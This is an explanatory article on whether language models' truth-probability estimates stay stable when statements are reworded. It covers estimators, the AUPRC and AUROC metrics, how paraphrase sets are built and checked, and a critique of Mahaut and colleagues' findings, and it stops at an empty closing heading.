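# How stable are language models' truth probabilities when statements are reworded?

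## What is a language model's truth probability, and how is its accuracy scored?

A language model's truth probability is a number between 0 and 1, extracted from the model, that estimates how likely a given statement is to be true. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. None of these is the probability that a statement is true, so researchers use several indirect methods to get one. Models produce falsehoods as fluently as facts, and a reliable truth probability would let a user or another program set aside doubtful statements.

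A language model's truth probability for a statement ought to depend on the statement's meaning, not its wording. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* using automatically generated paraphrases. They found that accuracy over a whole test set hardly changed, while the probabilities for many individual facts changed considerably. Both results can hold at once, and explaining why requires defining the probability and what "accuracy" measures here.

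### One fact, two wordings

Mahaut and colleagues distinguish facts from statements. They define a fact as a piece of information that accurately represents a state of the world. A statement is a sentence, and it is truthful if its meaning reports such a state. Many statements can report the same fact, in English or in any other language. For example, someone who is certain that Paris is a city in France will not doubt that Paris is a French city. For simplicity, Mahaut and colleagues use only minimal facts, such as "The Louvre is in Paris", and exclude combinations such as "The Louvre is in Paris, which is in France".

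The ordinary laws of probability imply that both wordings deserve the same degree of belief, or credence. *Probability Laws*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states these laws for sentences. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, a logical truth has probability 1, and if A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. If S and T are equivalent, then S and not-T cannot both be true, but one of them must be, so "S or not-T" is a logical truth and P(S) + P(not-T) = 1. Since P(not-T) = 1 − P(T), it follows that P(S) = P(T).

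Strictly, the proof covers only logical equivalence, and the two Paris sentences are equivalent because of what "French" means. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) close that gap with a requirement they call semantic coherence. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" are not logically equivalent in form, but they describe the same state of affairs, so a method for measuring belief should return the same answer for both. They argue that an instrument that gives very different readings of the same thing is a poor basis for inference. They also ask what one could make of a system that scored "seven is larger than two" very differently from a reworded version, since there would be no good way to say what the model believes. They treat coherence as a matter of degree, because people are not perfectly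 coherent either, but they do not assume it is automatic. In their own earlier experiments, a method labelled more than 80% of common facts correctly, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences.

There is also an argument from betting. Suppose a bookmaker sells and buys tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true, and prices the ticket at 90 cents under one wording and 60 cents under another. A customer can buy the cheap ticket, sell the dear one and keep 30 cents whatever the truth turns out to be. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, build a measure of incoherence on this idea. They treat a model's probabilities as prices in a market and compute the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. Their formula for a statement and its negation carries over directly to two wordings with probabilities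 p and q:

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right)$$

For p = .5 and q = .6, the guaranteed profit is about .01, which is also Paleka and colleagues' threshold for a failed check. For .9 and .6, it is about .13. The same gap of .10 gives a larger profit near the ends of the scale, roughly .057 for .89 and .99. They wanted a measure that grows smoothly because a little noise is harmless. An election model can still be useful if it gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next.

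### Statements and questions

A truth probability is assigned to a complete statement. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" should get a high truth probability. P(I know) is a different quantity that estimates, from a question alone, how likely the model is to answer correctly. If a model reliably answers "Paris" when asked "What is the capital of France?", that question should get a high P(I know).

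The distinction comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They say that the first quantity concerns the world and the second concerns the model, because different models can answer different questions. The correct value of P(I know) therefore varies by model. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct as the target. This can give odd results. For example, a model that picks numbers at random when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four, so it will seem to "know" the answer with probability .75. Mahaut and colleagues use a target that takes less computation. They let the model give its single most probable answer, word by word, and label the question 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not.

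### How each estimator gets its number

An estimator is any method that extracts one of these quantities from a model.

A trained probe estimates whether a statement is true from the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements with known truth values on six topics, including cities and chemical elements. They fed the statements to a language model, which they left unchanged, and recorded the 4,096 numbers that one layer produced at the last token. They then trained a small neural network, with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to separate the true statements from the false using these numbers. A final sigmoid function gives an output between 0 and 1, which is the truth probability. To keep the probe from merely learning what true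 sentences about a particular topic look like, they always tested it on a topic left out of its training. On test sets that were roughly half true and half false, average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2 7b.

Mahaut and colleagues follow this recipe with about 54,000 training statements and the hidden states of the 24th layer. For P(I know), they use the same method with different labels, so that the probe learns to predict from a question's hidden states whether the model's answer will be right. Other versions differ in detail. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also trains a probe with a single linear layer, which amounts to logistic regression. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces factual knowledge from training data to model output, tries every layer and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples.

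Every version of the probe receives only the model's hidden states, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are contemplating. A probe's output of .7 also may not represent a 70% probability. When Azaria and Mitchell moved from their own statements to sentences the language model had written, the best threshold for separating "true" from "false" rose from the natural .5 to about .88 for the most accurate layer.

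Sequence probability needs no training. The model has already computed a probability for each token of the statement given the tokens before it, and the estimator averages the logarithms of these:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \ldots, u_{i-1})$$

Here u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the statement. The average is zero or negative, so exponentiating it gives a number between 0 and 1 without changing the statements' order. (Negating the average before exponentiating it gives perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.) For P(I know), Mahaut and colleagues apply the formula to the tokens of the question.

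A sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its truth. Azaria and Mitchell give examples using the probability of the whole sentence. OPT-6.7b gives "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence so often. It also gives "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player, a far lower probability than the false "Kevin Durant is a baseball player". Averaging over tokens removes most of the penalty for length but doesn't correct for rare words. Of all the estimators, this is the one we should least expect to be stable under rewording, because it measures how probable the wording is. The trained probe did better on the same sentences, but its scores also changed with the wording. It gave .99 to "Kevin Durant is a basketball player", .71 when the surname had a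 typo, and .05 to the "basketeer" version.

Surrogate token probability is the probability a model gives to an answer such as "Yes" or "True" when asked whether a statement is true. Mahaut and colleagues offer the options "Yes/No/Maybe" and use the log-probability that the next token is "Yes". To estimate P(I know), they ask whether the model knows the answer to a question. Kadavath and colleagues present the options as "(A) True" and "(B) False" and compare the probabilities of the two labels. Haller and colleagues put six worked examples in the prompt and divide the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

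Normalizing can affect whether a score looks stable under rewording. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of .30 and "No" .10 for one wording, with the rest spread over other words. For a second wording, it gives "Yes" .15 and "No" .05. The raw probability of "Yes" has halved, but the normalized score is .75 both times because the ratio of "Yes" to "No" is the same. Someone who finds that surrogate token probabilities swing under rewording should first check whether those probabilities are normalized.

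The most direct method is verbalized confidence, in which the researcher asks the model to write its confidence as a number. Mahaut and colleagues ask for a confidence level between 1.0 and 10.0 that the statement is correct, discard replies that contain no number, and rescale the rest. For questions, they ask how confident the model is that it can answer. The number is generated text, so a model can write "9" for nearly everything.

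Measuring agreement between sampled answers works only for questions. It can't be used for truth probabilities, because a finished statement leaves nothing for the model to fill in. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and measures how far they agree. The idea is that a model with a firm answer will keep giving it. Mahaut and colleagues sample ten answers and pass every pair to a separate model that judges whether one text follows from another. Their estimate of P(I know) is the average of that model's scores.

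The estimators also require different levels of access to the model, which often determines which one researchers use. They can't use a trained probe on a model that is available only through a chat window.

| Estimator | Access to the model | Labelled training examples | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Hidden states, hence the model's weights | Yes | Statements and questions |
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities, or repeated sampling as a substitute | No | Statements and questions |
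| Surrogate token probability | Token probabilities, or repeated sampling as a substitute | No | Statements and questions |
| Verbalized confidence | Text output | No | Statements and questions |
| Agreement between answers | Text output, sampled several times | No | Questions |

### Two meanings of "P(True)"

Papers use the label "P(True)" for different things. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced it, used it for the probability a model assigns to the claim that a particular sampled answer is correct, which they obtained with a true-or-false prompt. Later authors used the name for the prompting method itself. Haller and colleagues use it for the surrogate token method, as do Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, which compares ten ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers. Mahaut and colleagues use it for the truth probability, which every estimator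 in the table except the last is meant to estimate. In *LUMOS*, "p_true" is the output of a trained probe.

Papers use "P(True)" in different senses, which can mislead readers. Haller and colleagues report that P(True) is less robust than their linear and non-linear probes. That comparison hardly makes sense as Mahaut and colleagues use the term, because they treat a probe as an estimator of P(True). The meaning of "P(IK)" varies too, and Xia and colleagues list it as the name of one particular probe. Mahaut and colleagues also mislabel one heading, using "P(IK)" for results on true and false statements that the text below reports as P(True).

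### Precision, recall and AUPRC

To score an estimator, a researcher needs a test set of statements whose truth is known. Suppose a user accepts as true every statement whose score reaches some threshold. Precision is the share of accepted statements that are true, and recall is the share of true statements that are accepted. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. With a threshold of zero, the user accepts every statement, so recall is perfect and precision equals the share of true statements in the test set.

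Any single threshold is an arbitrary choice. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, avoids it by lowering the threshold step by step through all the scores, plotting precision against recall, and taking the area beneath. The usual way to compute that area is average precision:

$$AP = \sum_{k} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

P_k and R_k are the precision and recall at the k-th threshold, counting down from the highest score, and R₀ = 0. When no two scores are equal, recall rises only at each true statement in the ranking, and by the same amount each time, so the formula reduces to the mean of the precision values at the true statements.

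Take three true statements and three false ones, with these scores:

| Rank | Statement | Score | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 (true) | .95 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | T2 (true) | .80 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | F1 (false) | .60 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | T3 (true) | .55 | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| 5 | F2 (false) | .30 | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| 6 | F3 (false) | .10 | 3/6 | 3/3 |

The true statements sit at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = .917. The only blemish is F1, which outranks T3. Had T3 come third, the result would have been 1. (Software that joins the points of the curve with straight lines gets .903 from the same six scores, so two papers can differ slightly through their programs alone.)

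### What counts as a good AUPRC

An AUPRC of .6 can be poor or excellent, depending on the prevalence, which is the share of positive items in the test set. If a score carries no information about truth, the statements above any threshold are in effect a random sample of the test set. Precision, the share of true statements among them, then stays near the prevalence at every level of recall, so the curve is flat and the area under it equals the prevalence.

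This holds exactly for a score that is the same for every statement, and closely for random scores on a large test set. On a very small test set, random orderings average above the prevalence. With three true statements out of six, they average .645 instead of .5, because precision is 1 at the top rank whenever a true statement lands there by chance. With the 13,600 test statements that Mahaut and colleagues use, the excess is negligible, at about .0003.

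They made one false version of each true statement by swapping in a wrong object ("Victor Hugo was born in China"), so half of their statements are true and the floor is .5. For their questions, the positive items are those that the model under test answers correctly, so the floor varies by model, from .11 to .27.

AUPRCs with different floors are not directly comparable. Suppose each false statement in the six-statement example stands for ten, all with the same score. The estimator behaves exactly as before, but there are now thirty false statements to three true ones, and ten of the false ones rank above T3. The precision at T3 falls from 3/4 to 3/13, and the AUPRC from .917 to .744. Subtracting the prevalence overcorrects, giving .417 for the first set and .653 for the second. Mahaut and colleagues conclude that P(I know) is harder to estimate than truth because AUPRCs are lower on questions,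 by about .1 for the best probe. They may well be right, but the floor was also lower on questions, by at least .23, so the lower AUPRCs alone cannot establish it.

Tied scores cause a separate problem. A threshold cannot pass between two statements with the same score, so they enter the accepted group together. Suppose a model, asked for its confidence, writes 9 for T1, T2, T3 and F1 and writes 5 for F2 and F3. The first threshold accepts the four statements scored 9, three of which are true, so the AUPRC is .75. A program that wrongly breaks the tie by file order would report 1 if the true statements come first and .639 if F1 comes first. Ties are especially common in verbalized confidence, because models tend to reuse a handful of round numbers.

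An appendix by Mahaut and colleagues appears to show the effect. It lists precision at recall levels of 90%, 70% and 50%, and for verbalized confidence on statements, precision is .32 at all three levels for seven of the eight models. One would expect a stricter threshold to leave precision unchanged if nearly all the statements share a score. The value of .32 is harder to explain, because even a constant score has a precision of .5 on a test set that is half true. It would fit a set in which about a third of the statements were true. It seems safer to rely on the fact that precision stays the same across recall levels than on its value.

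### AUROC

Many papers report a different summary, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. That curve plots the share of true statements accepted against the share of false statements accepted across all thresholds. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. The six statements make nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The estimator orders every pair correctly except T3 and F1, so the AUROC is 8/9, or .889.

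An uninformative score has an AUROC of .5 whatever the mix of true and false statements. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that always returned the same number had an AUROC of exactly .5. With thirty false statements instead of three, the example's AUROC is still .889, because the share of correctly ordered pairs is the same. This makes AUROC the better metric for comparing test sets with different mixes. AUPRC is more relevant to someone who filters statements, because it better reflects how many of the accepted ones are false. Many high-scoring false statements lower it, even when they are a small share of all false statements. Both metrics use only the order of the scores, not their size.

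A faithful paraphrase of a statement keeps the original's label, so every reworded copy of the test set has the same prevalence and their AUPRCs are comparable. With questions, the label can change, because a model may answer the reworded question correctly after failing the original. If a researcher then updates the labels, the prevalence changes, and so does the AUPRC expected from random scoring.

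## How are paraphrase sets made, checked and sampled?

A paraphrase test needs several wordings of each statement with the same meaning. Mahaut and colleagues had a language model write the paraphrases, used a second model to discard those that changed the meaning, and drew at random from the rest.

### From one statement to ten paraphrase sets

The statements come from T-REx, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Victor Hugo", "was born in" and "France". A fixed template for each relation turns these entries into sentences. For P(I know), Mahaut and colleagues use short questions from PopQA, a dataset that covers both well-known and obscure subjects.

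Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a model from the French company Mistral, is prompted to write ten paraphrases of each statement and question. The prompt allows changes to words and syntax but no added or omitted details. It also requires natural, plausible sentences that don't repeat the original or an earlier paraphrase.

They then delete duplicates and check the rest with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. They keep a paraphrase only if it and the original follow from each other. If they checked only whether the paraphrase follows from the original, they would accept "Paris is a city" as a paraphrase of "Paris is a city in France", even though it leaves out the country. On average, about eight paraphrases per item remain.

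Each paraphrase set is a copy of the test set that states the same facts in new words, with one surviving paraphrase picked at random for each item. Ten sets are drawn this way, and each estimator's AUPRC is computed on all ten without retraining the probe or changing the prompts.

The ten sets share some of their wordings. If an item has eight paraphrases, any two sets have a one-in-eight chance of using the same one, and all ten sets together use only about six of the eight. An item with a single surviving paraphrase has the same wording in every set. All ten sets contain the same facts, so the differences between them reflect the choice of wording and don't measure how well an estimator would do on new facts.

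Drawing one wording per fact gives every fact equal weight. Pooling all the paraphrases would make a fact with ten paraphrases left after checking count five times as much as a fact with two. The code that Mahaut and colleagues released includes a script for both kinds of average.

### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

Mahaut and colleagues print some of the generator's output but don't mark which examples passed the filter. Several don't strictly preserve the original meaning. For "Michie Mee is a [sic] actress by profession", Mixtral wrote the faithful "Michie Mee is a professional actress" and the less faithful "Michie Mee is an artist who acts for a living". The second paraphrase adds that she is an artist and omits that she is a woman, so strictly neither it nor the original entails the other. An entailment model may still accept the pair, because such models are trained on human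 judgments about what an ordinary reader would infer.

Some of the questions changed more in meaning. "In what city was Louis Renault born?" became "In what metropolis did Louis Renault make his appearance?" Not every city is a metropolis, and people make appearances in places where they were not born. The change could even alter the right answer, because the carmaker Louis Renault was born in Paris, but the jurist of the same name, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, was born in the small town of Autun. Another version, "Where did Louis Renault come into the world?", no longer asks for a city, so "France" would be a fair reply. Entailment is also an awkward test for questions, because a question is neither true nor false and cannot strictly follow from anything.

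A paraphrase that changes the meaning can make a coherent model look unstable. If the new sentence claims more than the original, a coherent model must give it a truth probability no higher than the original's, and may well give it a lower one. Suppose a fact has eight paraphrases, seven faithful ones that score .9 and one that has become false and scores .3. The standard deviation of the eight scores is .20, although every score is reasonable. The AUPRC can also fall, because the false paraphrase keeps the original's label of "true". These labelling errors mostly affect true statements, since a false statement usually stays false when its meaning shifts a little.

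Even with a low error rate, a set of several paraphrases can easily include one that changes the meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual questions and maths problems, and checked the paraphrases in more ways than Mahaut and colleagues did. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and then judged whether each asked for exactly the same information. Each pair also had to score at least .75 in both directions on an entailment model. Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. If 2% of paraphrases change the meaning and the errors fall at random, about 15% of items with eight paraphrases contain at least one error. If 8% do, almost half of the items contain one. These errors hardly affect an average over a whole test set, but they could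 badly distort a list of the least stable facts.

Faghih and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with a stricter filter on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also accepted it, which raised agreement with the human judges from 92.4% to about 97.7%. They conclude that loose filtering does not explain their findings. Their mismatch rate is the share of problems on which a model's result for the original wording differs from its majority result over all wordings. The results for weaker models support their conclusion, with the rate for Mistral 7B staying near 22%. But the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. When a model is highly reliable, faulty paraphrases may account for a large share of its apparent inconsistency.

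### What a strict filter removes

The rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini may also be lower because the stricter check removed valid but difficult paraphrases. Near-copies of the original are the easiest to accept, so a strict filter can leave mostly paraphrases that hardly test the model.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, compared several paraphrase generators on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. Their diversity score rises as the paraphrases of a question share fewer words and as their sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) lie further apart.

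| Generator | Judged to keep the meaning | Mean diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | .90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | .40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | .48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | .89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | .88 |

Someone who chose a generator by its pass rate alone would pick Qwen3-8B and get many near-copies. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 pass almost as often with nearly twice the diversity, so a capable generator can avoid most of the trade-off. (DeepSeek-V3 was judging its own work here, which may flatter its pass rate.)

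To avoid near-copies, Faghih and colleagues discard a paraphrase if the words it shares with the original make up 80% or more of the shorter text. This rule works better for long questions than for short facts. In Mahaut and colleagues' examples, "What is George Rankin's occupation?" becomes "What is George Rankin's job?" The two share four of their five words, so the rule would discard a good paraphrase, largely because the name takes up so much of the sentence.

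Faghih and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the instability that real users would meet, because people's wording varies more freely than filtered paraphrases do. They are probably right about difficult wordings, but undetected changes of meaning inflate the estimate. The results are a lower bound only if those errors are rare compared with the reported instability.

### When the generator is also under test

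Mahaut and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to write their paraphrases, and it is also one of the eight models they test. Three of the others are also from Mistral, and the remaining four are Falcon models. Language models tend to write sentences they assign high probability, so Mixtral probably assigns unusually high probabilities to its own paraphrases. Sequence probability is the estimator most vulnerable to this effect, which could by itself make the Mistral models look more stable than the Falcon models.

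The study by Faghih and colleagues has the same problem, because GPT-4.1-mini is among the 13 models tested. GPT-4.1-mini had a lower mismatch rate than the larger GPT-4.1 on three of the four datasets. This would be expected if a model handled its own phrasing better, but it is only weak evidence because the two models also differ in accuracy. A researcher could check by generating a second batch of paraphrases with an unrelated model and comparing the results.

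### Templates, back-translation and human rewriting

Experts can also write the variants by hand. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y" express the same relation between a series and a network. They started with one existing pattern per relation, added correct paraphrases from an automatic collection, searched Wikipedia for further phrasings, and wrote some themselves. Two more experts corrected the patterns and discarded any they could not agree on. Graduate students then judged a sample of 156 filled-in patterns and accepted 95.5% as paraphrases.

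Elazar and colleagues filled the patterns with facts from T-REx and had seven models predict the missing object, choosing from the objects that occur with the fact's relation. The models gave the same answer to two patterns for the same fact only 50% to 61% of the time. These figures measure agreement between answers, not truth probabilities, but researchers could use the same patterns to reword the T-REx statements that Mahaut and colleagues test.

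An expert has to check a pattern only once to use it for thousands of facts, but any mistake in it is repeated across all of them. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found several problems in ParaRel. Some combinations of pattern and fact were unidiomatic, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Some facts had two conflicting answers, with both Sony and Nintendo listed as the maker of the SNES-CD. Some answers overlapped, so a model that gave "Glasgow" for one wording and "Scotland" for another counted as inconsistent even though both could be true. They removed the duplicated facts, which cut the collection from 23,097 to 21,830, and showed that awkward phrasing and overlapping answers affected consistency in every model they tested.

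Back-translation means translating a sentence into another language and back. Elazar and colleagues drew on an automatic collection made partly by this method and partly by mining sentences that mention both subject and object. They left out some of its patterns because these were not correct paraphrases, but they do not report which method caused more errors. Mahaut and colleagues also use one-way translations into French and Polish as variants. They checked 100 translations by hand and found that these preserved the meaning, but they report no such check for the English paraphrases.

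People also change meanings when they paraphrase. For *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems and validated them all by hand. In one problem, two men adjust the wheels of their skateboards as they walk. The researchers accept "changing the settings on their wheels" but rule out a version in which the men re-wax their boards. They require a paraphrase to fit the situation and keep the correct label, which is enough for a study of right and wrong answers. A study of truth probabilities needs a stricter standard, because "She lives in Paris" and "She lives in France" can both be true, but someone unsure of her address should give them different probabilities.

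### Rewording the instruction

Two of the estimators, surrogate token probability and verbalized confidence, place the statement inside an instruction. Mahaut and colleagues reword only the statement.

Rewording the instruction while keeping the statement the same would test whether the estimate depends on how the researcher asks. The effect can be large. Faghih and colleagues cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to a prompt's format moved accuracy by up to 76 points, and Mahaut and colleagues warn that both of their prompt-based methods are sensitive to the prompt. Their trained probe and sequence probability use no instruction, so rewording it would affect only some of the estimators. A researcher who changed the statement and the instruction together could not tell which had moved the score. Studying both would require scoring every wording of the statement under every instruction.

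### Random draws and worst cases

Random draws estimate how a method behaves on a typical paraphrase from the pool. The pool depends on the generator and its prompt, and may not resemble what users write. For instance, Faghih and colleagues give their generator a randomly chosen hint, such as to reorder clauses or use a casual tone, and a different list of hints would produce a different average.

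A search for the worst paraphrase measures worst-case rather than average stability, and its result depends on how many paraphrases the researcher tries. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of causing an error, a single paraphrase would cause an error on 10% of questions, but at least one of five would do so on 41%, and at least one of ten on 65%. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found that results fell steadily as they included more paraphrases of each question, up to five. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order made almost no difference, so the decline did not come from a few bad ones at the end of the list.

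In practice, errors cluster on particular questions. Yu and colleagues took simple factual questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly and found that a single paraphrase caused an error on 9.9% of them, while at least one of five paraphrases caused an error on 26.0%. If errors were independent, the second figure would be about 41%, so some questions must be much more sensitive to rewording than others.

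These figures come from a generator that Yu and colleagues trained to cause errors. They rewarded it when its paraphrase led a model to a wrong answer, unless the judge decided that the meaning had changed. On TruthfulQA, the error rate of LLaMA-3.1-8B after one paraphrase rose from 34% with the untrained generator to 55% with the trained one. Much of this increase came from training the generator to produce more valid paraphrases, since an invalid one never counts as an error. The valid share rose from 65% to 87%. Dividing the error rates by these shares gives roughly 53% and 63% for valid paraphrases.

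Searching for the worst paraphrase also tends to turn up the judge's mistakes, because a paraphrase that the judge wrongly accepts despite its changed meaning is very likely to produce a "wrong" answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes may affect their results. Human review reduces the risk. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of medical language models, describes RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark used for worst-case analysis, whose creators generated ten paraphrases of each query with GPT-4 and reviewed them by hand.

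### Four quantities

A paraphrase experiment can yield four quantities. The table below reuses the six statements from the AUPRC explanation and adds invented scores for two paraphrase sets, A and B.

| Statement | Original | Set A | Set B | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (true) | .95 | .70 | .90 | .70 |
| T2 (true) | .80 | .65 | .70 | .65 |
| T3 (true) | .55 | .50 | .60 | .50 |
| F1 (false) | .60 | .60 | .75 | .75 |
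| F2 (false) | .30 | .35 | .25 | .35 |
| F3 (false) | .10 | .10 | .20 | .20 |
| **AUPRC** | **.917** | **.917** | **.806** | **.639** |

The mean shift compares the originals with the average over the paraphrase sets. Here that average is .861, so the shift is −.056. A shift can arise even if an estimator treats all paraphrases alike, because the originals differ from them in other ways. In Mahaut and colleagues' data, the originals follow fixed templates, and the probe was trained on sentences built from the same templates. The shift also depends on how the average is calculated. Faghih and colleagues include the original in their average over wordings, which pulls the average towards the original result.

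The set-to-set spread is the standard deviation or range of a metric across paraphrase sets. It shows how much a published AUPRC might depend on which paraphrases the researcher drew. The AUPRCs of sets A and B differ by .111, and their standard deviation is .056.

The within-fact spread, which is the standard deviation of the scores for different wordings of one fact, is .10 for T1 and .025 for T2. Whether a spread of .10 is large depends partly on how much the scores differ between facts. Srikanth and colleagues make this comparison for right and wrong answers by splitting the total variance into variance within problems and variance between them. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If it gets every wording right on 80% of problems and every wording wrong on the rest, two paraphrases of the same problem always give the same result. If it instead gets 80% of the wordings right on every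 problem, two paraphrases agree only 68% of the time (.8² + .2²).

The worst case takes the lowest score for each true statement and the highest for each false one. In the example, this lowers the AUPRC to .639, well below that of either set, because it combines T1's low-scoring wording from A with F1's high-scoring wording from B. The lowest AUPRC among ten random sets is therefore not a worst case in this sense. Worst cases from studies that tried different numbers of paraphrases are not comparable either, because each extra wording can only worsen the result or leave it unchanged.

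## How much does AUPRC vary from one random paraphrase set to another?

Mahaut and colleagues scored their estimators on ten random paraphrase sets. AUPRC varied by 5 to 10 percentage points from set to set, and the largest standard deviation was about 3 points. They concluded that all the estimators are robust to paraphrasing. However, they tested models that are now well out of date, and some of the published figures cannot be right.

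### Models and test data

The eight models all came out in 2023 and belong to the Falcon and Mistral families. The Falcon models have 7 billion or 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the Mistral models have 7 billion or, for Mixtral, 46.7 billion. Each size in each family comes as a base model, trained only to continue text, and an "instruct" model, trained further to follow instructions.

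For truth probabilities, Mahaut and colleagues started with 34,000 true statements from T-REx. They made a false version of each by replacing its object with one from another fact with the same relation, so a false birthplace is still a place and the sentence stays grammatical. They kept 6,800 true and 6,800 false statements for testing and trained the probe on the rest.

For P(I know), Mahaut and colleagues used 14,000 PopQA questions and kept 2,800 for testing. PopQA lists several acceptable forms of each answer, so a correct answer is less likely to be marked wrong because of its phrasing. The questions are hard. Mahaut and colleagues cite an accuracy of 30% for ChatGPT, and none of the eight models they tested did better.

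### Accuracy on the original wordings

Mahaut and colleagues plot the AUPRCs for the original wordings without printing the values, but another of their experiments gives enough information to calculate most of the probe's scores. They applied the probes trained on T-REx to PopQA questions recast as statements, such as "The answer to 'In which country is Washington?' is 'South Korea'". For seven of the models, they list the new AUPRC and its difference from the T-REx score. The T-REx column below is calculated from those two numbers.

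| Model | Probe's AUPRC on T-REx | Same probe on recast PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | .96 | .80 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | .96 | .81 |
| Falcon-7B | .91 | .66 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | .87 | .59 |
| Mixtral | .96 | .78 |
| Mistral-7B | .93 | .62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .93 | .75 |

The probe beat sequence probability by .3 on average. The probe averaged .93 on T-REx, so sequence probability must have scored roughly .63, not far above the floor of .5. Each estimator's results were similar across all the models.

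Surrogate token probability and verbalized confidence depended much more on the model. Both require the model to follow a prompt, and both worked better with instruct models than with base models. Both also worked better with large models than with small ones, except that Mistral-7B-Instruct did unusually well. It was the only model for which verbalized confidence came close to the probe. In all other cases, the probe scored at least .1 higher than every other estimator.

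Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the probe, because only the probe had training data. That data also came from the same templates as the test statements. On the recast PopQA statements, which had new facts and a new sentence pattern, the probe's score fell by between .15 and .31.

The probe was also the best estimator of P(I know) for every model. The other estimators scored close to or below chance, except with Falcon-40B-Instruct.

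### The result on ten paraphrase sets

Mahaut and colleagues then scored the ten paraphrase sets with the same probes and prompts. They reasoned that a robust estimator should have an equally high AUPRC however the items are worded.

They report that AUPRC remained stable for all methods, with an "absolute variation between 5% and 10%". The trained probe varied most when it estimated P(I know), and its standard deviation was highest, at 3 points, on Mistral-7B.

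A variation of 10 points is compatible with a standard deviation of 3 if "variation" means the gap between the best and worst sets. Ten random draws from a normal distribution span 3.08 standard deviations on average, which is 9.2 points here. By the same ratio, a gap of 5 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.6. Whatever the distribution, ten numbers with a standard deviation of 3 must span between about 6 and 13 points.

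Variation of this size is unlikely to erase the probe's lead on statements, because the probe beat sequence probability by about 30 points and nearly every other estimator by at least 10. Smaller differences are less certain. The probes for Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B are only 2 points apart on the original statements, so a different choice of wordings could reverse their order. Comparing the two scores on each paraphrase set would show whether it does. A set that happens to contain awkward wordings may lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. Mahaut and colleagues had the data for this comparison but don't report it.

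They also don't give the mean shift from the original wordings. An estimator that lost 20 points on every paraphrase set would have a set-to-set spread of zero but fail their own definition of robustness. They promise full result tables in an appendix, but the appendix shows the AUPRCs for the ten sets only as plots.

### Is the variation too large to be random?

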